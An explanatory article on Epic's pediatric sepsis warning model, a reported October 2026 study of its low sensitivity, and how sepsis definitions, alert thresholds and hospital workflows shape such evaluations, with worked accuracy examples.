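# Epic's Pediatric Sepsis Model and the October 2026 Study of the Cases It Misses

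## Sepsis in children and how a warning model is scored

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. The Epic pediatric sepsis model, a proprietary program in the hospital record software of the American company Epic, scores a child's risk of sepsis and can alert emergency department staff. In October 2026, a study in *JAMA Pediatrics* found that the model catches only about a third of sepsis cases in emergency departments and does worse for Black children and children under five.

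### Sepsis and the feverish child

Most childhood infections run their course without harming any organ. In sepsis, the lungs, circulation, blood clotting or brain begin to fail. These four systems count toward the Phoenix criteria, the 2024 international definition. Weiss, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Surviving Sepsis Campaign International Guidelines for the Management of Sepsis*, reserve the term septic shock for sepsis in which the circulation is failing. The signs are a drop in blood pressure, a buildup of lactate in the blood (a rough sign that too little blood is reaching the tissues), or a need for drugs to maintain blood pressure.

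A child developing sepsis can at first look the same as a child with a passing virus. *Not too sick, not too well* (Roland, Horeczko and Snelson, 2024) describes an 18-month-old called Anya who has had a cold for a couple of days. She arrives flushed and quiet, with a temperature of 40.1°C, a heart rate of 165, fast breathing and cold hands and feet. She also looks around and reaches for things. Older protocols would have flagged her as at risk of sepsis, but an ordinary virus could explain all of these signs.

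Sepsis is hard to recognize in children largely because fever can look like it. Fever speeds up the heart, changes blood flow to the hands and feet and makes a child listless, all of which are also warning signs of sepsis. Children between about six months and six years old depart furthest from normal during harmless infections. Checklists therefore flag too many children. Roland and colleagues cite a British study in which a traffic-light list of symptoms put only 6% of children seen in primary care in the green, no-urgency group. Software that uses vital signs relies on the same ambiguous measurements.

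Blood tests are of limited help. Confirming organ failure takes a lot of blood work, and doctors try to avoid drawing blood from a small child who probably has a virus. The common markers of inflammation have no cut-off that reliably rules a serious bacterial infection in or out. So emergency doctors often treat the fever and examine the child again an hour later. By then a child with a virus may be playing, but a child with failing organs will not have recovered. Roland and colleagues admit that this method is imprecise. Nobody has settled how far the heart rate must come down, and after a change of shift, the doctor who does the second examination may not have seen the child at the first.

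According to the Children's Hospital Association's *Can AI Predict Sepsis in Children?* (2026), children with sepsis who later develop organ failure often look stable when they arrive, and staff admit some of them to an ordinary ward or send them home.

### Treatment and the clock

Antibiotics attack the bacteria causing the infection, and intravenous fluid helps restore circulation. An early warning is useful because sepsis can worsen within hours, and it may let doctors start these treatments sooner. The guideline panel of Weiss and colleagues recommends antibiotics within one hour of recognition for a child with suspected septic shock. For probable sepsis without shock, it allows up to three hours so that doctors can first look for another explanation.

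The biological argument for treating sepsis quickly is strong, but the direct evidence is weaker, and the panel rates its certainty as very low for both time limits. In pooled observational studies, children who got antibiotics within two hours had about half the odds of death (odds ratio 0.51), but the 95% confidence interval, 0.22 to 1.19, includes the possibility of no benefit. A study of 19,515 children at 51 US hospitals found higher mortality among those treated in under 30 minutes and those who waited more than 330 minutes. The higher mortality among those treated earliest probably reflects doctors treating the sickest children first, a kind of confounding that makes observational data on timing hard to interpret.

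Fluids need more care than antibiotics because giving them early helps some children but can harm others. Where intensive care is available, the panel suggests giving a child in septic shock 10 to 20 milliliters per kilogram at a time, up to a total of 40 to 60 milliliters per kilogram in the first hour. For a 10-kilogram toddler, that is up to 600 milliliters. Staff should reassess after every dose and stop if the child shows signs of fluid overload. In hospitals without intensive care, the panel recommends against these rapid doses for septic children whose blood pressure is not low, based on evidence it rates as high-certainty.

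Tools that speed up the recognition of sepsis have not been proven to save children's lives. The panel found too little evidence to recommend for or against systematic sepsis screening in children. The only randomized pediatric trial it found compared screening through the electronic health record (the hospital's digital file on a patient) with no screening, and showed no difference in deaths, progression to shock or time to antibiotics. The trial was far from decisive, because its estimate for deaths was compatible with anything from a large reduction to a twentyfold increase.

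### How many children have it

In March 2026 Chanu Rhee and colleagues published national estimates of sepsis in children from one month to 17 years old in *JAMA*. They searched the records of 3,925,809 hospitalizations between 2016 and 2023 and found 51,542 with sepsis, or 1.3%, according to HealthDay's *EHR Based Definition of Pediatric Sepsis Demonstrates Strong Validity* (2026). They estimated 18,231 cases and 1,877 deaths nationwide in 2022. Neither number had changed significantly since 2016.

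About 10% of the children with sepsis died in the hospital. The rate was 0.7% among hospitalized children without sepsis, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Study: Nearly 1 in 5 pediatric hospital deaths involve sepsis*. The children with sepsis, including those who died, stayed 24 days on average, compared with four for hospitalized children generally. About 79% of the children with sepsis spent time in intensive care.

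These totals are lower than older estimates, which were based on diagnostic codes that hospitals apply unevenly. Those estimates ranged from 33,000 to 75,000 cases a year, according to *Sepsis linked to 18% of US pediatric hospital deaths* from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota. The death rate also depends on the method. CIDRAP's *Study: Nearly 4% of publicly insured US kids with sepsis die* describes a study of children on Medicaid, the public insurance program, in which 3.9% of those who caught their infection outside the hospital died within 30 days. Rhee's team found that 9.6% of children whose sepsis began outside the hospital died in the hospital. The two groups of children differ, but much of the gap probably comes from how each study defined a case.

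In the *JAMA* study, 72.6% of cases began before the child was admitted. Emergency departments therefore have to spot these cases, often at community hospitals, where most of these children go first. "The bulk of the problem is recognition of sepsis," said L. Nelson Sanchez-Pinto, a co-author of the study, in *New U.S. Estimates of Sepsis in Kids* (Lurie Children's, 2026).

Sepsis is even rarer in emergency departments, because nearly everyone there goes home. In *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis*, Alpern, Scott and colleagues (2025) studied 2.3 million visits at five health systems in PECARN, a research network for pediatric emergency care, to build prediction models unrelated to Epic's. They found that sepsis followed within 48 hours in 0.35% of the visits used for training and 0.37% of those used for testing. The true share is somewhat higher, because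 they left out children who already had sepsis in the first four hours of the visit.

A warning model in an emergency department probably has to identify only a handful of children in every thousand. *External Validation of the Phoenix Sepsis Score in Children* started from 822,072 potentially eligible emergency patients, of whom only 6,474, about 0.8%, qualified for a study of suspected sepsis. Of the 6,232 in the final analysis, 306 met the Phoenix criteria.

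### Epic

Epic makes electronic health record software, which hospital staff use to chart vital signs, order tests and drugs, and read results. It is the largest supplier to American hospitals, with 43.7% of the US acute care hospital market at the end of 2025. Those hospitals had 56.9% of the beds, according to KLAS Research data reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic grows EHR footprint among small health systems*. Epic's nearest rival, Oracle Health, had 21.9% of the hospitals. KLAS counts signed contracts and relies partly on information from vendors, and in *Uncertainty on Multiple Fronts Slowed EHR Purchases* (2026) it calls its data "directionally correct" rather than exact. The figures cover Epic's record software as a whole, so they give an idea of how many hospitals could use the pediatric sepsis model but don't include a count of those that do.

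### Five measures and a thousand invented children

Suppose 1,000 children come to an emergency department and ten of them have sepsis. The real share is lower, but using ten keeps the counts readable. A model gives each child a score from 0 to 100. The numbers below are made up and are not Epic's.

| Score | Children with sepsis | Children without sepsis | All children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or more: alert | 3 | 17 | 20 |
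| 30 to 59: no alert | 6 | 174 | 180 |
| Under 30: no alert | 1 | 799 | 800 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The *threshold* is the score at which the software raises an alert, in this case 60. Twenty children reach it.

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the model flags. Three of the ten children with sepsis scored 60 or more, so the sensitivity is 30%. The other seven set off no alert.

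*Specificity* is the share of children without sepsis whom the model correctly leaves unflagged, in this case 973 of 990, or 98.3%. High specificity is easy to achieve on its own. Software that never raised an alert would have a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero.

*Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged children who have, or go on to have, sepsis. Here it is 3 of 20, or 15%. People often confuse it with sensitivity because both fractions have the same three children in the numerator. Sensitivity divides by all the children with sepsis, while positive predictive value divides by all the flagged children. A nurse looking at an alert wants to know the positive predictive value, which falls as sepsis gets rarer, even when the model stays the same.

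Researchers use the same measures to grade any yes-or-no rule, including the one behind the national count. When Rhee's team checked their definition against a review of 581 high-risk patient records, its sensitivity was 69.9%, meaning it missed about three in ten of the cases the reviewers found, and its specificity was 93.1%.

The remaining measure, *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the model scores a random case above a random non-case. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

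The calculation for the table pairs each of the ten children who have sepsis with each of the 990 who don't, which makes 9,900 pairs. A pair counts as one point if the child with sepsis has the higher score and half a point if the two children tie. Children in the same row count as tied.

- The three children in the top row each beat 973 others and tie with 17, for 2,944.5 points.
- The six in the middle row each beat 799 and tie with 174, for 5,316 points.
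- The one in the bottom row beats nobody and ties with 799, for 399.5 points.

That adds up to 8,660 points out of 9,900, an AUROC of 0.87.

This model misses seven cases in ten, even though most readers of a medical journal would call its AUROC of 0.87 good. Well over half of the points come from the six children in the middle row. The model ranked them above most of the children without sepsis, which earns full credit in the AUROC, but their scores were below the threshold, so none of them set off an alert. The AUROC alone therefore doesn't show how many septic children the alert will catch.

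Lowering the threshold to 30 leaves the scores and the AUROC unchanged, but the model now catches nine of the ten cases. It also produces 200 alerts instead of 20, with a specificity of 80.7% and a positive predictive value of 4.5%. This is close to what a real model can do. When Alpern's team set the threshold of their better model to catch 90% of cases, its specificity was also 80.7%, as PECARN reports. Its AUROC was 0.94. Because sepsis was rarer among their patients than in the table, it took about 59 alerts to find one child who would develop it.

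## What the October 2026 study tested and found

The October 2026 *JAMA Pediatrics* study reported a sensitivity of about one third for the Epic model, so the model failed to flag roughly two of every three children with sepsis in emergency departments. The study's authors, hospitals, dates, and numbers of visits and cases remain unconfirmed, as do the model version, the threshold, the rule for deciding which children had sepsis, and whether staff saw the alerts. The other performance figures and their confidence intervals, the separate figures for Black children and children under five, the lead time before treatment, and what the missed children had in common are also unconfirmed. So are the study's stated limits, its advice to hospitals, and any response from Epic.

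### Reading a sensitivity of one third

Sepsis followed about 0.35% of the PECARN visits. At that rate, 10,000 emergency visits would include about 35 children who develop sepsis. A model with a sensitivity of one third would flag about 12 of them and miss about 23.

Those 23 children might still be treated, because a doctor or nurse may recognize sepsis without an alert. A correct alert may also make no difference if staff are already treating the child when it appears. The harm from a missed case therefore depends on what staff would have done without the model, which sensitivity doesn't measure.

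The number of false alarms depends on the model's specificity. Among the same 10,000 visits, a specificity of 99% would mean about 100 false alarms alongside the 12 correct alerts, and 95% would mean about 500. A hospital could reasonably keep the model as a modest backup to its staff's judgment at 99% and switch it off at 95%, even though it would catch the same 12 children in both cases.

The precision of the "about one third" figure also depends on how many children in the study had sepsis. If the model caught 10 of 30, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 19% to 51%, so the result would be consistent with a model that catches half of all cases. If it caught 100 of 300, the interval would narrow to between 28% and 39%. Only children with sepsis count toward sensitivity, so a large number of visits doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. Comparisons between groups of children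 are even less certain, because each group includes only some of those cases.

### Similar studies

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that a 2021 evaluation of Epic's adult model also found a sensitivity of 33%, but that evaluation covered 38,455 hospitalizations rather than children's emergency visits. The matching figures are not evidence that the two models work alike or fail for the same reasons.

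*Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis* appeared in *JAMA Pediatrics* exactly a year before the Epic study. It reports much better results, but they are for the PECARN researchers' own models, tested on visits from 2021 and 2022, and don't indicate how well Epic's model performs.

A third paper, *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025), in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*, is closer in subject. The researchers independently tested a commercial model at two emergency departments of a large pediatric health system, looking back at visits between January 2021 and April 2024 and comparing the model's performance with the vendor's own figures. The alert was live during that period, so when a child's score exceeded the threshold, a warning interrupted the nurse's work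 and prompted clinicians to call a sepsis huddle, a quick team discussion of the child. The title identifies the product only as "vendor developed", which is not enough to establish that the study tested Epic's model.

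## How a child's record becomes a score, an alert and treatment

A sepsis huddle comes near the end of a sequence that starts when a nurse first measures a child's temperature. Suppose Anya, the flushed 18-month-old with a temperature of 40.1°C and a heart rate of 165, comes to an emergency department that uses a sepsis model, and she is one of the few children with those signs who is developing sepsis. The model can help her only if every step between her arrival and her first dose of antibiotics works.

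### From triage to a score

At triage, the quick assessment of how urgently a child needs care, a nurse measures Anya's vital signs and enters them in the electronic health record. The model can use only what is in the record. If a nurse writes the heart rate on paper and types it in 40 minutes later, the model runs without it until then.

Some useful signs, such as capillary refill, depend on judgment. Capillary refill is the time a patch of skin takes to regain its color after someone presses on it, and slow refill suggests poor circulation. *Strengthening Pediatric Sepsis Response Through Analytics and Culture* (Vidrine, Eichinger and colleagues, 2025) describes an older alert at a Louisiana children's hospital that relied partly on capillary refill. Staff differed in how they assessed the same signs, triage routines varied, and some of the alert's inputs were missing.

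The software then combines the inputs into a score. The PECARN researchers tried two common methods in *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis*. Logistic regression gives each input a fixed weight, adds up the weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Gradient tree boosting adds up the results of many small decision trees, so a fast heart rate can count for more in one combination of signs than in another.

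A missing entry can lower the risk that a logistic regression calculates, as an example with invented weights shows. Suppose every child starts at −6, a sepsis risk of about 0.25%. A fast heart rate adds 1.5 and slow capillary refill adds 1.2. Anya has both, so her total is −3.3 and her calculated risk is 3.6%. If the nurse hasn't entered the capillary refill and the software treats the blank as normal, her total is −4.5 and her calculated risk is 1.1%. She is just as sick, but her score may now be too low to set off an alert.

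Blood tests are harder to use in a score, because there is no result unless a doctor is suspicious enough to order one. Software can treat a missing result as normal or fill in a typical value. Some models also use the fact that a test wasn't ordered, since doctors order fewer tests for children who look well. Such a score partly reflects the doctor's suspicion, so it tends to be low for children nobody is worried about.

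### What is public about Epic's model

Very little is public about how the model works. Norton Healthcare's *Suspected Sepsis, Sepsis and Septic Shock Guideline*, written for the hospital group's clinicians, describes the "Epic Pediatric sepsis screening tool" as a multivariable algorithm that runs continuously in the background and triggers an alert at a set threshold. "Multivariable" means only that the model combines several inputs, as logistic regression, boosted trees and nearly every other method do.

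Epic does not appear to have published the model's type, its full list of inputs, the hospitals and years its training data came from, or its update schedule. Hospitals that license the software may get more documentation than the public. These gaps make published results hard for outsiders to apply. A community hospital might want to know whether the model was trained on data from children like its own patients or mainly from children at large specialist centers. It would also need to know whether a study tested the version it runs.

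Vidrine and colleagues list the inputs of a "Pediatric Sepsis Model" at Kentucky Children's Hospital, but don't identify who made it. The model uses temperature, heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure, capillary refill, level of consciousness and the state of the skin. It also accounts for organ transplants, weakened immunity, tubes or lines already in the body, recent admission and two blood results, a liver enzyme and a count of immature white blood cells. Epic's model may well use similar inputs, because hospital staff routinely record them, but this is a guess.

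Hospitals also build their own sepsis alerts inside Epic's software, and these are easy to mistake for Epic's predictive model. Epic's *68 Minutes Sooner* (2018) publicized one from Nationwide Children's Hospital, which wrote a scoring system based on signs such as high fever, a fast heart rate and low blood pressure. With this system, Nationwide identified children with sepsis an average of 68 minutes earlier than with manual evaluation. That result is not evidence about the model in the October 2026 study.

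### From a score to an alert

The software compares Anya's score with the threshold. If her score stays below it, nobody gets a warning. This apparently happened with about two thirds of the children with sepsis in the October 2026 study.

Kentucky Children's uses two thresholds. A score above 30 triggers a notification to the child's nurse and another clinician, who assess the child. A score above 45 triggers an alert to a larger group and a huddle. Other tools use different scales. Loma Linda University Children's Hospital's *Pediatric Sepsis QSG* (2025), a staff guide to a sepsis score in Epic, sets the level of concern at 3 or higher on ordinary wards and 5 or higher in intensive care.

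The alert sometimes fails for mundane reasons. Children's Healthcare of Atlanta's *Utilizing Data Trends to Improve IPSO Sepsis Recognition in the Emergency Department* (2025) lists problems staff found with their own alert, which runs in Epic. In one or two cases it never fired, even though the department's board showed an "s", apparently the mark for possible sepsis. It also doesn't fire for any child in a trauma room, so if staff took Anya straight to one, she could meet every condition for an alert without triggering it.

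An alert can also come too late to be useful. The Atlanta team planned to study children whom staff had treated for sepsis before the alert fired. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found a median lead time of zero minutes for Epic's adult model at two county emergency departments.

Even when an alert fires in time, the person who receives it may dismiss it. Override rates for the old Louisiana alert ranged from 64% to 100%. Overriding is often the right decision because most alerts are false alarms. But a nurse who has correctly dismissed 20 alerts for children with colds may dismiss Anya's too.

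The Louisiana hospital wrote a new rule to replace the old one. It fires for any child with two abnormal vital signs, among other triggers. For a child under five, a temperature above 101°F (38.3°C) and a heart rate above 150 both count as abnormal. Anya would set it off, as would a child with the same readings and an ordinary virus.

The hospital compared the two rules on the same patients. Of 68 children with a final sepsis code in 2023, the old rule flagged 34 and the new one 54. During about four weeks in which the department had 3,401 arrivals, the old rule flagged 290 children and the new one 330, but only ten children set off both.

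Some hospitals have a nurse check the software's first alert before anyone else is notified. At Geisinger, a Pennsylvania health system, the first alert fires when a child's heart rate or blood pressure is abnormal for the child's age (Geisinger, 2025). The nurse then answers questions about capillary refill, high-risk conditions and consciousness. A yes leads to more questions, and if the answers indicate a risk of sepsis, a second alert prompts a huddle. Otherwise the nurse declines the screen and records a reason. This design probably prevents many unnecessary huddles, but one hurried answer can stop a correct alert.

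### From an alert to treatment

If nobody dismisses the alert, staff gather in a huddle to assess Anya. They may wrongly decide that she has a virus, in which case a correct alert will have changed nothing. In the Atlanta data, 14 of 17 children outside the trauma room had a huddle. The true share may be higher, because staff held some huddles without documenting them. Researchers who later study the alert from the records will count those huddles as missing.

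Hospitals can find some of these problems in advance. *Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Children* describes a project that used simulations to refine its alerts and huddles before introducing them on the wards in 2020 and 2021. The project then monitored how often staff held the huddles and how many alerts they received.

After the huddle, a doctor still has to order the antibiotics and fluids. At Loma Linda, one order starts the emergency department's sepsis guideline and pages a doctor in intensive care. Once the ordering doctor signs the orders, the software creates tasks for the nurse. A pharmacist or nurse then has to prepare the drug, and someone has to place an IV, which can be hard in a small, upset child.

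Most of the delay in giving antibiotics seems to come before a doctor orders them. *Poor Compliance with Sepsis Guidelines in a Tertiary Care Children's Hospital* (2018) found a median of 135 minutes between triage and the first antibiotic, and the wait for the order was the longest part. After the order, staff took a median of 7 minutes to obtain the drug and 17 minutes to give it, most of which seemed to be spent preparing it. An early alert could therefore save a lot of time in principle. The children whose care followed the guidelines were also more likely to have low blood pressure and worsening organ function, which suggests that staff are slowest to recognize sepsis in children who look fairly well.

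### How vendors' models perform in other hospitals

*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* covered 268,102 emergency visits before two departments introduced a model and 331,061 afterward. The model was less accurate than the vendor had reported. The researchers attributed the gap to differences in workflow, record-keeping and patients, all of which affect the steps Anya just went through. They also accounted for the threshold and for when alerts appeared in practice, which can make a model look worse than it does in a vendor's own test.

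The study's author list suggests that the vendor is Epic. Twelve of the 19 authors are also on the team list in DAISY Foundation's *Sepsis Early Recognition at Children's Healthcare of Atlanta* (2025), which describes that hospital system's sepsis program. The hospital system uses Epic's record software, but this doesn't confirm the vendor, because a hospital can run another company's model alongside Epic's records.

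A second comparison looks much worse for a vendor's model. The preprint *Development and Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model* (2025) concerns children in an emergency department who had received a rapid dose of fluid and were bound for intensive care but had not yet had antibiotics. The researchers used 5,534 patient encounters to train and test a local model that predicted which of these children would have critical sepsis within 72 hours. It reached an AUROC of 0.818, against 0.575 for the vendor's model, which was barely better than guessing at ranking these children. Here too, nothing confirms that the vendor is Epic.

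The comparison put the vendor's model at a disadvantage, though. A general emergency department model gets much of its AUROC from ranking sick children above the many who are obviously well, and the preprint's group contained hardly any obviously well children. In the earlier example of 1,000 invented children, the model's AUROC is 0.87 overall but falls to 0.62 when the 800 with scores under 30 are excluded. The local model had also been trained on that hospital's own patients for exactly this task.

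A low AUROC in this group is still a weakness, because these children are clearly ill and doctors could use help deciding whether they need antibiotics. The researchers ran their local model silently on another 1,058 encounters, without showing staff the results. Its sensitivity was 85% and its specificity 60%, so it would have flagged about four in ten of the children who did not have critical sepsis. That false alarm rate may be acceptable for children already on their way to intensive care, but it would be unworkable for every child who arrives. The silent run also could not show whether doctors would have given antibiotics any sooner if they had seen the results.

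### Whether alerts get children treated sooner

The evaluation at the two emergency departments did measure treatment, and the table gives its results for children with sepsis before and after the model went live.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases, as a share of all visits | 741 (0.28%) | 1,114 (0.34%) |
| Mean time to first antibiotic | 112 minutes | 102 minutes |
| Deaths within 30 days | 45 (6.1%) | 52 (4.7%) |
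| Moved from emergency department to intensive care | 646 (87%) | 941 (84%) |
| Days free of intensive care | 6 | 5 |

Children also received their first rapid dose of fluid 16.7 minutes sooner, a statistically significant change (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 31.8 minutes). The improvement in time to antibiotics was borderline, with an interval from 19.1 minutes faster to 0.1 minutes slower. None of the changes in deaths or intensive care was significant. The counts in the table are compatible with a change in the death rate anywhere from a fall of about 3.5 percentage points to a rise of 0.7.

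Even the faster fluids might not be due to the alert. A before-and-after study compares two periods, so its results combine the alert's effect with the effects of anything else that changed between them. Treatment times may already have been falling, staff may have received new training, or the mix of infections may have shifted. A change in the patients is especially likely because the study period began in January 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic.

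The Atlanta program changed several things at once. According to the DAISY Foundation, the hospital's team tested its huddles in simulations, met regularly to adjust them, and had frontline nurses teach and monitor their colleagues. Mean or typical times (the foundation doesn't specify which) fell from 97 to 79 minutes for antibiotics and from 53 to 38 minutes for fluids. The foundation credits the huddles and the people who ran them, and describes the trigger tool as one part of the program. Its account is a tribute to the team rather than a controlled study.

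It reports that the death rate fell from 17.9% to 8.6% among children whose sepsis staff recognized more than 72 hours after admission. Those children had left the emergency department days earlier, so an alert there can hardly account for the drop. The program may have contributed, since inpatient units had also adopted the huddles.

The rise in sepsis cases also makes the drop in the death rate hard to interpret. At the two departments in the vendor-model study, the share of visits with sepsis rose by about a fifth after the model went live. If the share had stayed the same, the second period would have had about 915 cases instead of 1,114. Sepsis may have become more common, but the alert may also have led staff to test more children and find milder cases that they would once have missed. If the roughly 200 extra children all had mild sepsis and survived, and the other 915 died at the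 old rate, the overall death rate would fall from 6.1% to 5.0%, most of the drop the study observed, without the alert saving anyone.

A gain of ten minutes may also be too small to affect deaths. *Delays to Antibiotics in the Emergency Department and Risk of Mortality*, the study of 19,515 children, linked higher mortality to delays of more than 330 minutes, far longer than the averages in the table. The paper also cites two studies that found increased risk after shorter delays. In a smaller study of intensive care patients, the added risk became statistically significant after three hours, and another study found higher odds of death after one hour.

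However, an average can hide an important benefit to a few children. If an alert brought treatment forward by three hours for one child in 18 and did nothing for the other 17, the mean time to treatment would fall by ten minutes. The children it helped would be those staff had overlooked, who probably have the most to gain. A future study could test this by reporting the mean and how many children waited a very long time.

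*Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) reports a randomized trial in four pediatric emergency departments, a design that avoids most of the problems of a before-and-after comparison. It is probably the one trial the guideline panel found. The trial's software, which the researchers don't describe as Epic's model, used machine learning to identify children who were not yet in shock but were at high risk of it. It assessed each child on arrival and again after two hours.

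All the departments began without the alerts and switched to them at different times, a design called a stepped wedge. For most of the trial, some departments had the alerts and others did not, so the researchers could separate the effect of the alerts from changes that affected every department at once, such as a bad winter for viruses.

Of 200,354 visits, 1,331 met the criteria for the main analysis, which covered children with suspected sepsis. The alerts barely changed the share who received both antibiotics and fluid within an hour of suspicion, which was 39.0% with the alerts and 38.9% without. Time to antibiotics and progression to shock didn't improve either. Staff liked the tool, which alerted infrequently, and the departments were still using it six months after the trial.

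This is the strongest evidence on whether such alerts improve children's care, and it is discouraging, but it doesn't rule out a benefit. For treatment within an hour, the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.61 to 1.88, which is consistent with either a sizable improvement or a sizable decline. The main measure also counted time from when staff suspected sepsis. If an alert led a doctor to both suspect sepsis and start treatment 30 minutes earlier, the measured time would be unchanged. The result for shock is harder to explain this way, because a child treated early enough to avoid shock would have counted in the alerts' favor regardless of when the timing began.

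## How the definition of a case and the timing of an alert change the result

The trial's result depended partly on the point from which its researchers measured time. A model's sensitivity depends on a similar choice about timing, and also on which children the researchers count as having had sepsis. No single test confirms sepsis, so every study needs a *reference definition*, a rule for deciding, independently of the model, which children had it. Changing that rule can change the sensitivity even if every child's score stays the same.

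### The Phoenix criteria

For almost two decades, the standard definition of sepsis in children was one from 2005, based on expert opinion. It counted infected children with signs of inflammation throughout the body, such as a fever and a fast heart rate, so it included many who were only mildly ill. In *International Consensus Criteria for Pediatric Sepsis and Septic Shock*, Schlapbach, Watson and colleagues (2024) replaced it with the Phoenix criteria. Their task force used records of more than 3 million hospital encounters in five countries to find the signs of organ failure that best predicted death among children with suspected infection. A child counted as having a suspected infection if staff had given antimicrobial drugs and tested for a microbe.

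The criteria give points for four organ systems.

| Organ system | Maximum points | What earns points |
|---|---|---|
| Lungs | 3 | Low blood oxygen despite breathing support |
| Circulation | 6 | Drugs to support the circulation, lactate of 5 mmol/L or more, low blood pressure for the child's age |
| Blood clotting | 2 | A low platelet count or other abnormal clotting tests |
| Brain | 2 | Markedly reduced consciousness, or pupils that don't react to light |

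A child with a suspected infection and at least two points has sepsis. If any of the points are for circulation, the child has septic shock. At the US hospitals in the data, 7.1% of children with suspected infection reached two points within 24 hours of arrival. Of those children, 7.1% died in the hospital, compared with about 0.2% of the rest.

Anya would score zero on arrival, because a fever and a heart rate of 165 add no points. Suppose three hours later her mean blood pressure has dropped to 40 mm Hg, which adds one point at her age, and a blood test shows 90,000 platelets per microliter, which adds another. She now counts as a case of septic shock. If nobody had ordered the platelet count, she would have one point and wouldn't count as a case, because a missing test adds nothing to the score.

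Treatment can also add points. A child gets a point for receiving one drug to support the circulation, and a child on a ventilator can get more points than a child without one for the same low oxygen reading. One child can therefore meet the criteria while an equally sick child does not, because their doctors made different treatment decisions. Schlapbach and colleagues list this use of treatments as a limitation of their criteria.

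The new Phoenix rule is much stricter than the 2005 rule. *Validation of the phoenix sepsis score in the pediatric emergency department* (2025) compared the two as predictors of outcomes such as death and bloodstream infection, and reported a specificity of 0.94 for Phoenix and 0.48 for the 2005 rule.

### What the criteria miss

*External Validation of the Phoenix Sepsis Score in Children* tested the criteria on 6,232 children at 11 emergency departments in Australia and New Zealand between 2021 and 2023, and only 306 met them. Doctors had admitted all 6,232 for injected or intravenous antibiotics, and each child also had either an admission diagnosis of sepsis or a rapid dose of fluid.

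Sixty of the children died in the hospital, and 33 of those had met the criteria. The criteria therefore had a sensitivity of 55.0% for death (95% confidence interval 41.6% to 67.9%), close to the 56.5% in the original data. This figure measures how well the criteria identify children who die, not how well a warning model identifies children with sepsis.

The sepsis criteria left out 27 of the 60 children who died, but some of those 27 probably did not die of sepsis. The researchers describe deaths from other causes and from diseases the children already had, as well as children who deteriorated after the first 24 hours, when scoring had stopped. The criteria did better with children who died or needed a machine to take over from the heart or lungs within 72 hours, since these early outcomes are more likely to be due to sepsis. Of these 36 children, 28 had met the criteria.

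Missing tests are a more serious problem, because more than 85% of the children had no clotting data and the score treated those blanks as normal. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong. A hospital that orders more clotting tests will find more Phoenix cases among the same children, and a warning model may not have flagged some of the extra cases.

### Definitions based on treatment and billing

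Some studies define a sepsis case as a child whom staff treated for sepsis, a definition known as intention to treat. *Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Children* used a definition of this kind and reported that the more sensitive of its model's two alert levels caught 100% of cases in the validation data.

A treatment-based definition can include far more children than the Phoenix criteria do. The Australian and New Zealand study's entry rule was based largely on treatment, and the study included about 20 times as many children as met the Phoenix criteria. A hypothetical model that flagged 200 of the study's 306 Phoenix cases and 1,000 of its other 5,926 children would have a sensitivity of 65% if only the Phoenix cases counted as cases, but 19% if every child in the study did.

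This approach leaves out the children who most need an alert. If doctors send a septic child home without treatment, the child isn't counted as a case, so a model's failure to flag the child isn't counted as a miss, and a correct flag is counted as a false alarm. A live alert can also add cases, because staff may start sepsis treatment in response to it.

Other studies use the diagnosis codes that hospitals put on their bills. Codes are easy to search, and *Development and validation of an early warning tool for sepsis and decompensation* used them to identify cases automatically among emergency visits at a children's hospital from 2013 to 2019. But a code usually doesn't record the hour when sepsis began, so it can't show whether an alert came in time.

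Coding habits also change for reasons unrelated to patients' health. According to *Sepsis in silico*, the use of sepsis codes in the United States rose while the use of codes for the infections that typically cause sepsis stayed level or fell, perhaps because of greater awareness and financial incentives. *Update on pediatric sepsis* describes a study of 44 US children's hospitals in which the death rate was 21.2% among patients identified by one set of codes and 8.2% among those identified by another. Testing a model on the first group would probably involve sicker patients and more obvious cases.

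### The Pediatric Sepsis Event definition

Rhee's team based its national estimates on a new rule, the Pediatric Sepsis Event. It requires a presumed infection and organ failure, with thresholds adapted from Phoenix to fit the data that hospitals routinely store. Software can apply it to millions of records without billing codes. According to CAP Today's *Generating national estimates of pediatric sepsis in U.S. hospitals using clinical data* (2026), the team ran it on data from 245 health systems that use Epic and 146 hospitals owned by HCA Healthcare.

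The rule had a sensitivity of 69.9% (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 79.8%) and a specificity of 93.1% (89.6% to 95.7%) when compared with the judgments of physicians at three hospitals, who applied Phoenix to the same records. Billing codes for severe sepsis and septic shock had similar specificity but lower sensitivity.

These error rates are acceptable for tracking national trends, but they can badly distort a test of a warning model. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 high-risk children, 100 have sepsis according to physicians. The rule would find 70 of them and wrongly add about 62 of the other 900, for a total of about 132 cases. A perfect model would flag exactly the 100 children with sepsis, but only 70 of them would be among the rule's cases, so the model's measured sensitivity would be about 53%. The distortion would probably be smaller across a whole emergency department, where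 most children are plainly well and the rule is less likely to add them by mistake.

### Criteria that were not made for screening

Schlapbach and colleagues did not design the Phoenix criteria for screening, and they warn against using the score to recognize sepsis before organ failure is obvious. By the time Anya has two points, some of the harm that an early alert is meant to prevent has already happened. The Australian and New Zealand researchers add that they calculated the score from a child's worst results over 24 hours. A doctor deciding whether to give antibiotics in the first hour doesn't have those results yet.

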